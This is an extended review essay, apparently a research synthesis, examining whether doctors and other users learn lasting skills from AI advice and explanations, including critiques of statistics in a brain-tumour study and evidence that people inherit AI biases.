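The explanations in this experiment showed how confident the system was, but not why. They didn't describe brightness, texture or any other feature that distinguishes a tumour from swelling. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether doctors can learn from lists of factors, similar cases or written reasons.

The heatmap may have helped because its three colours showed which parts of the tumour's edge were doubtful, while the plain display's single colour showed only where the system put the edge. A doctor who sees yellow in the same kind of place on three scans may look more carefully there on the fourth.

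For the doctors given poor advice, the heatmap's usefulness depended heavily on where the yellow and green appeared. The researchers deliberately lowered the system's accuracy but do not explain how they produced its confidence levels. If the system's confidence was low where it was wrong, the heatmap in effect marked the errors. Real systems don't always have low confidence when they are wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* includes a case in which a system was 99.3% confident in a wrong diagnosis. If the poor system in Jourdan's experiment had been equally confident in its mistakes, its heatmap might have done little to protect the doctors from them.

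This makes one of the researchers' practical suggestions risky. Developers often need data from real use to make a system accurate, but hospitals won't use it until it is accurate. Ellenrieder and colleagues suggest that hospitals could in some cases adopt an explained system early and let it improve over time, since explanations reduce false learning. A hospital would first need to know that the system's confidence falls where it makes mistakes. It would also need to know how well doctors perform while using poor advice, because that is when patients would be at risk. Jourdan reports no scores for the outlines that doctors drew with advice.

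### Numbers that do not match

The abstract reports that radiologists made 690 outlines, as does the university's announcement. The methods section reports 630, which matches 42 doctors making 15 outlines each. A total of 690 would require 46 doctors. The researchers may have excluded four people, but they do not mention any exclusions.

There is another discrepancy in the results for poor, explained advice. The researchers report an average gain of 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.18 over 33 rounds. They tested the gain with a *t* statistic, which is the average change divided by its standard error. The reported figures give

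*t* = 0.08 / (0.18/√33) ≈ 2.6,

but the published value is 4.74. The standard deviation is probably a misprint. A value just under 0.10 would give the published *t*, and it also fits the published test of all four groups together. That test gave an *F* statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, of 76.7. With a standard deviation of 0.18, *F* would have been only about 56.

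The confidence figures for the same group also contain errors. The reported standard deviation of 0.11 looks like a standard error, and the published *t* of 2.502 corresponds to a *p* value of about 0.02, not 0.09. None of this suggests that the main pattern is wrong, but the figures are least reliable for the group with the most surprising result.

A more serious problem is that the researchers treated the 126 rounds as independent, although they came from only 42 people. A doctor who follows bad advice in one round is likely to do so in the next, so three rounds from one doctor provide less evidence than one round from each of three doctors. In the worst case, her second and third rounds would add no information at all, and every *t* value would shrink by a factor of √3, or about 1.73:

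| Advice | Published *t* for the change in score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, unexplained | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Accurate, explained | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Poor, unexplained | −8.9 | −5.1 |
| Poor, explained | 4.7 | 2.7 |

With 10 or 11 doctors in a group, a value beyond about 2.3 in either direction would still be statistically significant. All four changes meet this threshold, though the last would not if the standard deviation really was 0.18.

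The benefit of explanations is less certain. Under the same worst-case assumption, and with the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from about 0.15 to 0.46 with poor advice and from −0.02 to 0.28 with accurate advice, which includes zero. The worst case is probably too pessimistic, because a doctor's three rounds won't be identical. But the experiment provides much better evidence that a confidence display protects doctors from bad advice than that it helps them learn from good advice.

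### Two conclusions that do not follow

Ellenrieder and colleagues found no significant difference in score changes between doctors who received explained advice from a poor system and those who received unexplained advice from a more accurate one (*p* = 0.309). They concluded that both kinds of advice lead to the same learning outcome, and suggested that improving explanations may do more good than improving accuracy.

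Accurate advice was 0.06 ahead, and although this difference was not significant, that does not prove the two were equal. The published confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.14, so the true advantage could be as large as the entire gain in the group with accurate, unexplained advice. The researchers would have needed many more doctors to show that the two were practically equal. Even if doctors learned equally from both systems, the systems might not be equally good for patients, who also depend on how well doctors do while they can see the advice.

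The researchers also report that doctors learn slightly less as their experience increases. They measured how much scores changed, whether up or down, and found an average of 0.20 among doctors with little experience of brain tumours and 0.16 among the others (*p* = 0.070). This measure cannot distinguish between experienced doctors who learned little from good advice and those who sensibly resisted bad advice. The reported group sizes, 68 rounds by less experienced doctors and 58 by more experienced ones, are also odd, because each doctor did three rounds and neither number is divisible by three.

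### Later experiments

There seems to be no direct replication. The closest later work, *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports two preregistered experiments with 576 medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China. The trainees, who were new to reading scans, attended a lecture and a workshop with ten real cases, then classified 30 CT scans as showing cancer or not. The cancers had been confirmed from tissue removed in surgery, and the harmless nodules by three years of follow-up. The AI system was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

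Unlike the radiology experiment, the second experiment, with 240 trainees, included a group that read all 30 scans without AI. Another group had AI for the first 15 scans only. On the last 15 scans, which were new to everyone, the group that had used AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the group that had not. Since both groups had practised on the same number of scans, the difference of about 10 percentage points is good evidence that people can learn from a system's advice, at least in the short term.

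It is less clear whether the explanations contributed. The display outlined the nodule, gave the probability of cancer and listed measurements such as the nodule's volume and density. No group used the AI without those measurements on the first 15 scans, so their effect is unknown.

In the first experiment, trainees whose workshop used the full display later scored 3.2 points higher without AI than trainees whose workshop had no AI. In the second, a workshop that showed only the nodule's location and the probability of cancer led to a gain of 4.7 points. The reduced display thus had the larger effect on accuracy, although He and colleagues describe its effect as smaller. These results suggest that novices can learn a fair amount from examples paired with good predictions. They don't show that the measurements were useless, because the two experiments involved different people and the scores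 covered different sets of scans. The full display may have had another benefit, because trainees who saw it in the workshop were later better at judging how often they were right, while those who saw the reduced display were not.

Smaller studies of AI in training have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, describes one in which medical students got better at spotting hip fractures after training with AI, and another in which AI made no significant difference to how well students read chest X-rays. The first group trained on 100 cases and the second on 15. The chest system was also less accurate, since it had to look for several conditions at once. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports a trial with 12 residents learning to assess breast ultrasound scans. Those who trained with computer assistance scored 52 on average, compared with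 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The comparison between the computer and the expert is very imprecise because the trial had so few residents.

These studies compared training with and without AI, so they don't show what an explanation adds to the advice. Two experiments outside radiology tested this more directly. *The Role of Learning in Appropriate Reliance* (2023) reports that showing people similar examples can improve their learning while they make decisions with AI. Förster and colleagues, who used Street View pictures, found that explanations also improved the performance of people who already knew more about the task. Both results make it more plausible that explanations can teach, but neither experiment tested the confidence heatmap that Jourdan's doctors used.

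## Whether people keep the skill when the system is removed

Eight radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists) took a stricter test than the brain tumour experiment, in which some of them never got advice and the final cases were new to everyone. They looked for five abnormalities, including collapsed lungs and nodules, in 500 chest X-rays. All eight first read 150 X-rays alone. The researchers then split them into two groups of similar skill and experience. Both groups read the same 200 X-rays, but only one used a detection system as a "second reader", which gives its findings after the resident has given theirs. Everyone then read a final 150 alone.

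While the system was on, the residents who had it found 53% of the abnormalities, compared with 43% in the other group, and raised fewer false alarms. On the final 150 X-rays, the two groups found 44% and 46% and no longer differed in false alarms.

With four residents in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small learning gain. If every reading were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on the final X-rays would range from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 4. The true uncertainty is greater because readings by the same resident resemble one another. Still, the residents seem to have kept little or none of their 10-point advantage.

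The group without AI hardly improved either. The median resident had found 43% of the abnormalities at the start, so both groups learned almost nothing from practicing on 350 X-rays. The residents apparently had no way to find out which of their readings were right, except by trusting the system when they had it.

By contrast, He and colleagues found that trainees in China read lung scans better on their own after practising with AI. But these trainees were new to the work and had only one question to answer about each scan, and a newcomer can improve quickly by learning a rule or two. The chest X-ray residents had some experience and were looking for five different things, and their main problem was overlooking more than half of them. A mark on a missed nodule shows where that nodule is, which may not help much in finding the next one.

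### Better scores with the system on

Some studies of "upskilling" do not test people after the system is removed. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight residents rated the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays, scoring each of six lung zones from 0 to 3. Each resident rated 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with AI always visible. As support increased, their errors shrank and their agreement with one another rose from 0.665 to 0.813, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

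This is a gain in assisted performance. The residents did not go back to working alone afterwards, so we don't know whether they had learned anything. Their better agreement with one another could also come from all eight copying the same AI. When the residents could choose, they asked for the AI in 70% of cases, but only one of the eight reported looking mainly at the map that explained its scores.

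In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), a pilot study of cleft lip and palate in unborn babies, junior radiologists examined the same 200 cases in four rounds. Those in the AI group detected 86 to 90% of the clefts, compared with 77 to 83% in the comparison group. The AI group also did better on 100 randomly chosen cases. But these tests, too, may not have measured unaided skill, because the paper attributes one junior radiologist's better retention to "the assistance of" the system.

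### An explanation without the answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, studied whether people pick up knowledge as a by-product of getting advice, which they call incidental learning. Online participants chose which of two meals had more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each fact came up three times with different meals, first as a pre-test, then with some form of help, and finally as a post-test. Questions about seven other facts came in between.

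The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

*c* = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has closed half the gap to a perfect score, so *c* is 0.5. When a score falls, the formula divides the change by the earlier score instead.

In each of three experiments, participants got AI help with some facts and answered alone on others. After answering alone, they found out whether they were right, and for some of those facts they also read a one-sentence explanation. The table shows the average learning under each condition.

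| AI help in the experiment | People | With AI help | Told right or wrong | Told right or wrong, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation shown first | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer, then the AI's answer and explanation | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

When the AI gave its answer and explanation together, participants did better on the current question but learned no more than they did from being told just "Correct" or "Not quite". When it gave only the explanation, they learned more than twice as much as from that feedback. The effect size *r* was 0.23, between small (0.1) and medium (0.3), and the result held in a replication with about 300 new people.

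The likely reason is that an answer makes the explanation unnecessary. Someone who sees which meal to choose can click on it, while someone who sees only that avocados are a significant source of fat has to find the avocado and draw the conclusion. Gajos and Mamykina got the idea from research on navigation by Dey and colleagues, who showed people their position on a map with or without arrows for each turn. Both groups found their way equally well, but the group without arrows learned more about the route.

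Withholding the AI's answer did not seem to make its help less useful while participants had it. On the questions with help, participants given only the explanation achieved 42% of the possible improvement, compared with 34% and 39% in the two experiments where the AI also gave its answer.

Explaining without giving the answer would be harder in radiology. When the question is whether there is a nodule, a box around it gives the answer. Software could more easily withhold its verdict on whether the nodule is cancer and instead describe its edge and its growth since the last scan, but that description would have to be right. The AI in these experiments was simulated and never made a mistake, and most participants finished within minutes and learned facts that fit into a sentence. The screen design may also have helped, since green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and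 to the answer when there was one.

### Advice or a verdict

People did not learn when they answered first and then saw the AI's answer and explanation. Gajos and Mamykina had expected them to, because this order should make people compare the explanation with their own reasoning. But the same people learned about three times as much when they answered first and then read a similar explanation with "Correct" or "Not quite".

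In both cases, participants had chosen an answer before reading anything. "Not quite" meant that their answer was wrong, whereas the AI's answer was an opinion from a system that, as far as they knew, sometimes made mistakes. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read a verdict on their own work more carefully than advice they can ignore, or may take human experts more seriously than an AI. The chest X-ray residents also read each film before they saw the system's findings, and they showed no measurable learning.

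People learned just as much from the explanation alone, so a verdict isn't strictly necessary. But a verdict can show them when the explanation is false, so they don't have to depend on it being true.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes an experiment that compared advice and feedback more directly. Cabitza and Vicente gave 289 medical students either AI advice alone, advice with the AI's confidence, or feedback after every case on whether they and the AI had been right. The students then diagnosed 30 cases without help, all of which depended on a criterion they had not been told about. Cabitza and Vicente conclude that what the students learned depended on the kind of support.

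The correct answer was "positive" in all 30 cases, so a student could score well either by having discovered the hidden criterion or by having become more inclined to say "positive". Including cases where the correct answer was "negative" would have distinguished the two.

People can also learn from the consequences of their own actions. In *Let people fail!* (2024), Matarese, Rea and colleagues gave 55 people half an hour to learn to run a simulated nuclear power plant. Some could ask a talking computer or a humanoid robot what it would do next and why, while others had only the controls. In the final knowledge test, the self-taught group beat three of the four assisted groups, although the researchers had expected people with an explaining assistant to learn more. The self-taught group's advantage came from test questions that described the state of the plant and asked for the reason behind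 an action.

The self-taught participants had taken more actions in the half hour and had damaged the plant more often. Part of their advantage may therefore be extra practice, since asking for advice and listening to it takes time. There were only 11 of them, and the researchers tested the computer groups in Germany and everyone else in Italy, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that an assistant can keep learners from making mistakes they would have learned from. Learning from such mistakes has to take place in a simulator, because trainees can't be allowed to damage a real reactor or harm a patient.

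### Why pilates rather than weights

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) kept the AI's answer and changed the explanation. They started from the premise that people who ask why usually have an alternative in mind. If a doctor was going to prescribe medication B and the AI recommends medication A, she needs to know what A does for this patient that B doesn't, rather than everything in favour of A. A *contrastive explanation* gives that difference.

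Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for invented people. Natalie, for instance, is 62 and retired, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. To produce a contrastive explanation, the software must first predict the participant's choice. The researchers built a scoring rule that takes a weighted sum of how well an exercise suits a person's fitness, goals and preferences. They fitted one set of weights to an expert's rankings and another to the choices of lay people working without help. The lay weights predict that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, while the AI suggests pilates.

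The software then uses the expert weights to subtract one exercise's points from the other's, factor by factor. With invented numbers, pilates might get 3 points for flexibility and 1 for muscle, while resistance training gets 0 for flexibility and 2 for muscle. The differences are +3 for flexibility and −1 for muscle. A language model turns them into prose: resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. Factors on which the exercises score the same do not appear.

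Each participant made five choices alone, then 14 with or without AI, depending on their group, and then five more alone. The AI was simulated and gave the right answer on 10 of the 14. The analysis covers 628 people in five groups. The table shows their performance on the last five choices, adjusted for their performance on the first five. The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference from the group without AI divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

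| Help during practice | Correct afterwards, without AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 0.30 |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 0.40 |
| Own choice first, then contrast with it | 43% | 0.47 |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 0.65 |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with the predicted choice than from the ordinary explanation (*d* = 0.35), and they were about equally accurate with both while they had the AI. The gain of 8 points is less than half a question out of five, but it is good evidence that the content of an explanation matters, because both groups received recommendations from the same AI.

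The comparisons with the group that had no AI are less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people and excluded some, including those who answered too fast. They also excluded people in the AI groups who scored below 20%, but they do not mention this rule for the group without AI. The published statistics imply that 87 people remained in that group and between 125 and 146 in each of the others, so the exclusions probably did not affect all groups equally. Participants may also have learned one expert's priorities rather than facts about exercise, since the correct answers appear to come from weights fitted to that expert's rankings.

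Buçinca and colleagues think contrastive explanations are most useful when there are many options. If the only question is whether a nodule is malignant or benign, every reason for one answer already counts against the other. The approach seems better suited to a doctor choosing between several treatments or a pilot choosing between several airports. To predict the user's choice, developers would also need records of what people decide without AI, and those will become scarce if everyone always uses it.

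### Who learns from explanations

In the street-picture experiment by Förster and colleagues, the improvement in learning among people who knew less was in how much they *felt* they had learned. The researchers asked participants to rate their learning and separately counted how many of ten pictures each person matched to the right city. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.06, so how much people felt they had learned was almost unrelated to how well they had done.

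On average, participants got 5.3 of the ten pictures right. Judging from the published correlation, those who saw explanations got about a quarter of a picture more than the others, which could easily be chance. The direct effect of explanations appeared only among people with more prior knowledge, although Förster and colleagues had expected explanations to raise scores most among those with little. That effect was about a third of a picture and was not significant by the usual standard (*p* < 0.1).

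Both the test and the measure of knowledge were rough. The score covered all ten pictures, including the first, which everyone matched before receiving any feedback. Participants never found out the true city, and the AI was wrong about one picture in eight. "More knowledgeable" meant having visited Germany or Israel at least once, so someone who had only spent a weekend in Munich was also counted as more knowledgeable about Tel Aviv. Some prior knowledge may still help. One explanation highlighted red brick buildings, which are typical of Hamburg, and someone who had been there would get more from it.

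In the last round with Spitzer and colleagues' mammogram tutor, the 127 novices who had seen heatmaps and labelled examples classified 84.7% of new images correctly, compared with 82.4% for the 122 who had seen only the examples. Over all rounds, the heatmaps' advantage had a *p* value of 0.077, which Spitzer and colleagues call significant, although the usual threshold is 0.05. Both groups made most of their progress in the first three rounds. The novices therefore seem to have learned mostly from the labelled examples.

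Some people may benefit more than that average shows. Participants who scored low on a questionnaire about thinking in pictures improved by 19 points with heatmaps and by 12 without them. A heatmap may save such people the work of finding the relevant area. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak too, and the first score came from only six images per person.

Studies disagree about whether beginners learn the most. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes a hip fracture study in which students with lower initial scores gained the most from training with AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, participants with less education kept a modest benefit after losing the assistant. Förster and colleagues' scores suggest that beginners do not learn the most.

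Willingness to think may matter as much as prior knowledge. Gajos and Mamykina found that people who enjoy mental effort learned more from explanations without answers than those who enjoy it less (0.39 compared with 0.26). Buçinca and colleagues similarly found that, after contrastive explanations, people more inclined to consider other views got 52% of the final questions right, compared with 42% for those less inclined to do so.

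### Chatbots that hand over the solution

Language models can explain almost anything, but they will also do the work if asked. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. About half had an assistant that would give them the solution if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used it did worse on these than those who had worked alone.

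*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports an average loss of 0.42 standard deviations after AI help, across trials with 1,222 participants in total. At that size, the average person who had used AI would score lower than about two thirds of those who had not. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. These people may have been weaker or less interested to begin with, so the result doesn't show that hints would have prevented the loss. The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was removed.

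Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding themselves which kind of help people get. In the high-school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues, one group of students had an assistant designed as a tutor. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), this version largely removed the harm that unrestricted access did to later exam results. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that in earlier research, assistants that withhold answers have prevented losses in skill but have not yet made people better than those who worked without AI.

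Some experiments found no lasting effect. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites work by Karny and colleagues in which assistance helped people while they had it but left them neither better nor worse afterwards. *Verification Learning Theory* describes a preregistered experiment in which management consultants did data-science tasks better while they had GPT-4, but afterwards knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

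Results are more encouraging for medical trainees who use a chatbot to study. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, a trial with 45 first-year residents, those who used the chatbot did better in an exam shortly afterwards than those who used traditional materials. Those who also discussed the material with teachers did best. But the chatbot gave only limited help with interpreting ultrasound images, so the trial is better evidence about studying than about learning to read scans.

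### The cost of answering first

*Cognitive forcing* is a design that makes people think before software helps them, usually by asking for their own answer first. Some versions show advice only on request, or make people wait before they can submit a decision. The design is usually meant to reduce overreliance, and earlier experiments found that it does.

Answering first has been less effective at teaching people than feedback theory would suggest. People did not learn from it in the meal experiment or the chest X-ray trial. In the exercise experiment, people who answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs got 43% right afterwards, which was not significantly different from the 39% after ordinary explanations or the 47% after the contrast with a predicted choice. People who answer first still need something to correct them. The best-supported sequence is an attempt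 followed by the correct answer and a reason, which a good teacher with an answer key can provide without AI.

People also tend to dislike an AI that criticises every decision after they make it. Buçinca and colleagues had worried that it would seem like a micromanager. Participants who received this criticism felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than those who saw the contrast before deciding, though they did not find the task significantly less enjoyable or more demanding. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, so a hospital that chose software by its doctors' preferences could easily choose a version that taught them less.

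Doctors may object less than paid volunteers to forming their own view before getting AI support. Savardi and colleagues asked their eight residents when they would want that support in practice, and most preferred to form their own view first. But the group was small, and trainees have more reason to want to learn than a specialist with a full list of patients.

Recording a first reading also takes time. If it adds 30 seconds to each scan, a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day loses 20 minutes. A hospital could reduce this to 5 minutes by asking for a first reading on only ten of the 40, chosen at random so that she couldn't pick only the easy ones. It would also get a regular record of how well she reads without help. The hospital would have to follow up those ten patients to find out whether she or the system was right, which would probably cost more than her extra 5 minutes of work.

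### Few doctors and short delays

Most of these experiments tested lay people within minutes of practice. The doctors were mainly trainees, with eight residents in the chest X-ray trial and mostly beginners in the brain tumour experiment. The consultants were experienced professionals, but data science was not their field. None of the experiments involved pilots or air traffic controllers. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a specialist who has read scans for twenty years, who has less to learn and more knowledge for judging an explanation.

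Nearly all the tests used new cases, which is a strength, though the brain tumour experiment is the main exception. But new cases can be very similar to old ones. A question about a different meal containing avocado tests whether someone remembers a fact about avocados, whereas a radiologist needs to recognise cancers that look unlike any she has practised on.

Any delay between training with AI and testing without it was short. *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* reports a randomised experiment with 82 students, who were tested without AI one day after an hour of training. Contractor and Reyes waited a week. *Verification Learning Theory* cites a month-long study in which talking to an AI improved people's judgements of claims while it was available, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the four weeks. That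 study had no comparison group, so accuracy may have fallen because the later claims were harder or because people became tired of the task.

None of these experiments tested experienced specialists in their own field, on new cases, weeks or months after they had practised with explained advice. Pedersen and colleagues did follow working doctors in Norway after the AI was removed, but their colonoscopy system gave no reasons and they had no comparison group without AI.

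A proper trial would need far more doctors than the chest X-ray study had. Before training, its eight residents found between 35% and 57% of abnormalities, which suggests a standard deviation of 7 or 8 points. With that much variation, researchers would need 30 to 40 residents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, or about half as many if the pre-test predicted the final scores well. They would also have to stop the comparison group from using similar software in the months before the final test, which will get harder as more hospitals install it.

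## What people learn when the advice or explanation is wrong

If people can learn from a system's correct answers, they can presumably also pick up its errors. What they learn would depend on whether the advice, the explanation or both are wrong. Suppose a system calls a harmless nodule malignant and gives no reason. A trainee who trusts it may start calling similar nodules malignant, but she has to work out for herself which features make them similar. If the system adds that the nodule is malignant because its edge is smooth, she gets a false rule, but also a claim she can check, and she may know that smooth edges make cancer less likely. If the nodule is malignant and the system still cites its smooth edge, she learns to give the right answer for a false reason, which does no harm until she applies it to a benign nodule with a smooth edge.

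### Keeping a bias after the system is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, studied wrong advice given without an explanation. Participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. They could see the cells and knew that more dark cells than light ones meant disease (the researchers reversed the colours for half of the participants). A simulated AI labelled each picture "positive" or "negative". Its labels were correct except on pictures with 40% dark cells, which it always labelled positive.

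The researchers then switched the AI off. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, did the same with 86 medical students. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, again studied online participants and warned some of them beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people working alone misclassified the kind of picture that the AI always got wrong.

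| Participants | Had used the AI | Had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Online, 2023, second experiment | 18% | 5% |
| Online, 2023, third experiment | 33% | 7% |
| Medical students, 2025 | 26% | 1% |
| Online, 2026, third experiment, no warning | 24% | 6% |
| Online, 2026, third experiment, warning | 15% | 6% |

In the third experiment of 2023, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the pictures, and 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes. The group that started with the AI got 37% of the critical pictures wrong while it was on and 33% wrong afterwards, even though the screen showed that it was off. The other group started alone and did well, but got 37% wrong once the AI was on, so practising alone first did not protect them from its advice.

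Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or may have learned a new rule from the AI. The second seems more likely. The AI had never labelled pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, and these pictures had no right answer, so an inattentive person should have guessed. In the third experiment, however, people who had used the AI gave these pictures the AI's preferred label 3.7 times out of five, compared with 2.7 times in the other group. The people who had used the AI seem to have lowered the threshold for "positive" from more than half dark to somewhere below half.

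The medical students who had used the AI also made slightly fewer mistakes on other pictures (almost none, compared with about 2%). *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* points out that a shift in a single threshold could explain both this small benefit and the much larger harm.

People can learn from advice without reasons because they form their own idea of a disease from labelled examples, as He and colleagues suggest their lung-scan trainees did. If the labels are consistently wrong for one kind of scan, people should learn a wrong idea in the same way. But the mistakes probably have to follow a pattern. Trainees who had practised with the AI later shared fewer mistakes with one another than trainees who had not, even though the AI made a few mistakes. If they had all picked up the AI's errors, they would probably have shared more.

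A clinician can also pick up a model's judgements without anyone intending to teach her. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a clinician called Rickard at a children's hospital, where researchers were testing a model for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, without using its outputs in anyone's care. Rickard nevertheless began to predict the outputs. Over three years she reduced the share of children with hydronephrosis she sent for invasive nuclear scans from 80% to 58%, according to SickKids, which considers the change good for patients. This is only one case, and her practice might have changed anyway. But if the model had been wrong about one group of children, she could have learned its errors as well.

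### Warnings and time

A warning seems to help a little. In the 2026 experiment shown in the table, participants who received a warning made fewer mistakes after the AI was removed than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. While the AI was on, the warning had almost no effect (32% wrong compared with 35%). In an earlier experiment in the same paper, a similar warning roughly halved mistakes after the AI was removed, from about 28% to 14%.

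The wording of a warning about errors may also matter. Vicente and Matute told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told a second group that 80% were correct, and told a third group nothing. When the students later worked without the AI, the groups misclassified 7%, 13% and 19% of the critical pictures, respectively, though these differences could be due to chance. The third group estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but this did not tell them which recommendations were wrong, and they followed the wrong ones most often.

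We don't know how long such a bias lasts. Vicente and Matute call the influence long-term, but their participants started the unaided pictures right after the assisted ones. In the second experiment, errors on the critical pictures fell from 35% to 18% as soon as the AI was turned off, and they might have fallen further by the next day. The task was also so easy that nobody needed an AI. A radiologist reading a difficult scan has less reason to trust her own eyes over the system, so she might pick up more of its bias. But she might also know enough about the disease to resist it.

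### Doctors who saw every outcome

The people classifying pictures could check the AI only by looking at the cells. In the two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), participants saw the outcome of every decision. The 223 participants said they worked as doctors, and had more than ten years of experience on average. Each saw 60 invented patients with a rare disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive, without giving reasons. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

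The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Drug | AI's label | Patients treated | Doctors' rating | Correct rating |
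|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Works | Barely sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Barely sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' decisions made the labels look true. The doctors gave the drug to fewer of the "barely sensitive" patients, so at these treatment rates about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover but only 14 of the 30 "barely sensitive" ones. A doctor who counted recoveries under each label would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the mistake, she had to compare only the patients she had treated, who recovered equally often in both groups.

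That doesn't explain the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients in each group recovered whatever the doctor did. The doctor had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to see that the drug was useless, and the average doctor left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" group untreated. The rating of 67.6 is close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered, so many doctors may have reported how their treated patients did without asking how they would have done without the drug. Vinas and colleagues describe this as an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment because treatment and recovery often occur together.

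The doctors knew nothing about the disease or the AI, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to an official classification may be sensible in that position, since medical training encourages it. Another limitation is that participants reported their own profession on a survey website. Still, the result matches the team's earlier work with the general public. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, people also came to believe in a useless treatment, so medical training does not seem to have protected the doctors much.

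### A reason for a wrong answer

There is less evidence about wrong advice that comes with a reason. Some of the experiments on learning from explanations included some wrong advice, such as four of the 14 exercise recommendations, but the reported gains combine what people learned from right and wrong advice.

Studies of people's immediate reactions suggest that a stated reason does not usually expose a mistake, and it could make the mistake more convincing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode stayed about the same (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, written reasons often misled people new to AI, while bar charts most often misled people with experience of it. Someone who accepts a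 wrong answer and its reason could apply a false rule to the next case, though neither study tested this.

### The right style for the wrong reason

*Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when correct advice comes with false reasons. In the study, 160 people classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. After reading a short description of each style, they classified six images alone, twelve with or without help, and six new ones alone. They then described the styles in their own words.

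The help came from a language model, GPT-4o, whose answers were correct. One group of 40 saw only its answers, a second also saw correct explanations of up to three sentences, and a third saw the answers with explanations that did not fit them. For example, a person might read that a building was Art Nouveau because of its strict geometric shapes, which are typical of Art Deco. The remaining 40 people had no AI help. Another language model graded everyone's descriptions.

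| Help with the twelve images | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer with wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Afterwards, people who had seen wrong explanations were 9.2 percentage points less accurate at classifying images than people who had seen correct ones, a difference of about half an image out of six. The published test statistic implies an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of about 0.39 and a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −1 to 20 points. Spitzer and colleagues call the difference significant, but their corrected *p* value was 0.085, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

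The paper's claim that wrong explanations impaired people's knowledge is true only in comparison with correct explanations. People who saw wrong explanations still scored 12 points higher than those who had no AI, and about the same as those who saw only the AI's answers. The wrong explanations therefore didn't cause false learning in the sense of a fall in unaided skill. People who saw them probably learned from the twelve correctly labelled pictures and gained nothing from the text.

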